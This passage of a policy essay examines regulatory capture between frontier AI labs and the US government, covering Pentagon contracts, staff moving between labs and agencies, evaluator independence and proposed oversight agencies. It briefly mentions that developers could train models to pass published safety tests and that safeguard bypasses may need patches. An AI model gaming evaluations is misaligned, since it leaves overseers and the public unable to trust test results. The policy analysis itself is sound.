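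Internal documents could settle much of this dispute. Sacks would have a strong case if they showed that Anthropic chose which dangers to publicise based on the effect on competitors, or privately lobbied for thresholds that applied to its rivals but not to itself. It would weaken his case if Anthropic supported a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, or if experts with no stake in the company confirmed the dangers.

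The public evidence doesn't fit the claim about start-ups well. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, and Amodei's June 2026 proposal both mainly target large developers, so they would burden few start-ups except those trying to reach the frontier. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customise. A company trying to burden start-ups could have used that worry to demand rules for small models too. Anthropic is also unlikely to have been the main cause of state regulation, given how many state AI bills Lehane had already counted by March 2025.

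No new federal law has followed Amodei's September proposals. This weakens any claim that Anthropic controls Washington, but it does not rule out a failed attempt at regulatory capture.

Sacks prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability, in which courts make a company pay for the harm its product causes, rather than through official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also says safety is up to developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Liability is harder for companies to capture because no single agency administers it. But it works mainly after the damage, and a company can't fully compensate victims of a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Governments can also use both approaches, as the European Union does with its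 AI Act and the strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026.

### How the state can capture companies

Government pressure can also make a company less willing to criticise officials. After Sacks's attack, Amodei published a statement that disputed "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic and stressed views it shared with Vice President Vance. In December 2025 he met Trump officials and senators to improve relations. This looks like a response to pressure, but Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms two months later. The penalties that followed gave other labs a reason to avoid a similar fight. Anthropic also lost support outside the government when 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment in the company worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

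Contracts can also restrain criticism less openly, through secrecy. A lab that does classified work may be unable to tell the public when it learns that its model has failed in an operation. After OpenAI signed its classified deal, The Intercept (2026) complained that the company and the Pentagon were withholding "the only proof that matters: the contract itself". This secrecy also prevents employees from checking the assurances their executives give them.

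Fear of losing control of the company may also be a motive. One of Biddle's OpenAI sources recalled worried discussions about whether the government might nationalise the company, and speculated that staying close to officials was a way to prevent this. A former employee feared that if AI began designing its successors, it might do so inside a secret military project, which outsiders could see into even less than a private company.

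The government's power over American labs extends to their foreign customers. The Financial Times opinion piece *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, about OpenAI's programme for other countries, asked readers to imagine how much leverage Washington would have if it could turn off AI around the world. The June 2026 order showed that Washington could do this to two models, at least temporarily.

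The labs supported pacing although Trump opposed it, which is evidence that the government has not completely captured them. But it is weak evidence about military work, where the labs have more to lose and outsiders can't see which objections executives held back.

### Moving between the labs and the government

Many people have worked for both AI companies and the government. OpenAI hired more than a dozen former national security officials from both parties, according to Jacobin (2025). Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, had worked for the director of national intelligence, overseen special operations forces as a senior Pentagon civilian, and been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June.

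Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration, where Kelly had directed the AI Safety Institute, Buchanan had advised Biden on AI, and Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Trump officials criticised these appointments, so hiring former officials doesn't always bring influence with the next administration. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI had hired the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, from Amazon.

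People from AI companies have also gone to work inside the government. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA in 2026 while still employed by the company.

Safety testing has a similar problem. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, later led AI safety at the government's testing institute, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR, the evaluator Karpf doubts, grew out of a nonprofit Christiano founded. None of this suggests misconduct, but it shows that governments have few expert judges to choose from who have no ties to a lab.

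Federal law limits some of these conflicts. Officials, including many part-time ones, may not take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on, and senior ones must usually wait a year before lobbying their old agency. But the law generally lets a former official join a lab at once and advise its lobbyists behind the scenes. It is also poorly suited to regulating general advice, because an executive serving part-time in government can recuse himself from his employer's contracts and still persuade the Army that it needs the kind of AI his employer sells.

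### What defenders of the alliance can say

Governments need people who understand frontier AI, and most of those people work in the industry. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An agency that small can't judge the most capable models without help. But its size is also a reason for the government to hire more experts, because officials who rely on a company to explain its product can't easily tell when the explanation is wrong.

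Some secrecy is necessary. If the government published its tests of what AI can do in a cyberattack, attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. These risks don't justify hiding the rules on how the military may use a model. OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement, apparently without harming any operation.

Elected governments are also an important check on corporate power, since a state too weak to overrule an AI lab couldn't protect the public from it, so close supervision of labs isn't necessarily state capture. The test is whether officials act under a law passed by Congress, give reasons, and accept court review. The government did not meet that standard when it punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

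### Possible remedies

Rasser proposes the most detailed alternative, an AI security agency created by law and built on CAISI. It would review each new frontier model for 30 days before release, largely in parallel with the developer's own tests. If somebody reported a serious danger in a released model, the agency would have 72 hours to check that claim against its existing results. It could then order a temporary fix, but the order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

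The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow way to bypass a model's safeguards might require only a software patch and monitoring, while an acute threat could lead to an emergency order. In June 2026, this range of remedies would have given officials options other than leaving Anthropic's models alone or cutting off every foreign user.

To prevent regulatory capture, Rasser wants fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public versions of its findings, limits on conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before staff can join the companies they regulate. Congress would fund the agency directly, rather than through industry fees, and would have to renew it periodically. Rasser cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a well-equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. He works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief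 executive Eric Schmidt, but the rules he proposes would also apply to Google.

These safeguards deal well with secret, improvised decisions but are less secure against a determined president. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent commissions while their lawsuits continued, although Congress had given them fixed terms. Waiting periods would also make it harder to recruit experts whom labs can pay far more, which is partly why Rasser would allow higher salaries than the civil service normally offers. He wants several accredited evaluators to compete for work, but labs that can choose among them may pick the most lenient. The agency could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself.

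*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for private governance instead of a central regulator. It warns that AI companies might capture such a regulator, and that lawyers, healthcare firms and universities might do so too, to block AI that threatened their business. Private governance would reduce political control, but private overseers who depend on labs for income would face the conflict Karpf describes. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries and found that federal agencies and industry consortia had both set up effective approaches that could serve as models for AI, in the belief that market forces alone were not enough.

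Smaller changes could improve the voluntary testing scheme that Trump created in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres to check the government's classified tests. Under the proposal, officials would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The research centres would be more independent of the labs than contractors the labs pay, but many rely on Pentagon money and might hesitate to contradict the Pentagon. The Brennan Center asks who would have the final say if government testers and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe. Unless the law specifies who decides, the dispute would probably become another private negotiation.

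None of these proposals would settle what the military may do with AI. The Pentagon could address this by publishing each contract's permitted uses, safety requirements and limits, and sharing secret operational and technical details only with congressional committees. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on acceptable risks before the military relies on AI, and want existing military safety standards kept. They admit that reaching such agreement can take years or decades. In the meantime, the Pentagon could require evidence that a model is reliable at each job, such as translating Arabic or identifying a vehicle, before soldiers use it for that job.
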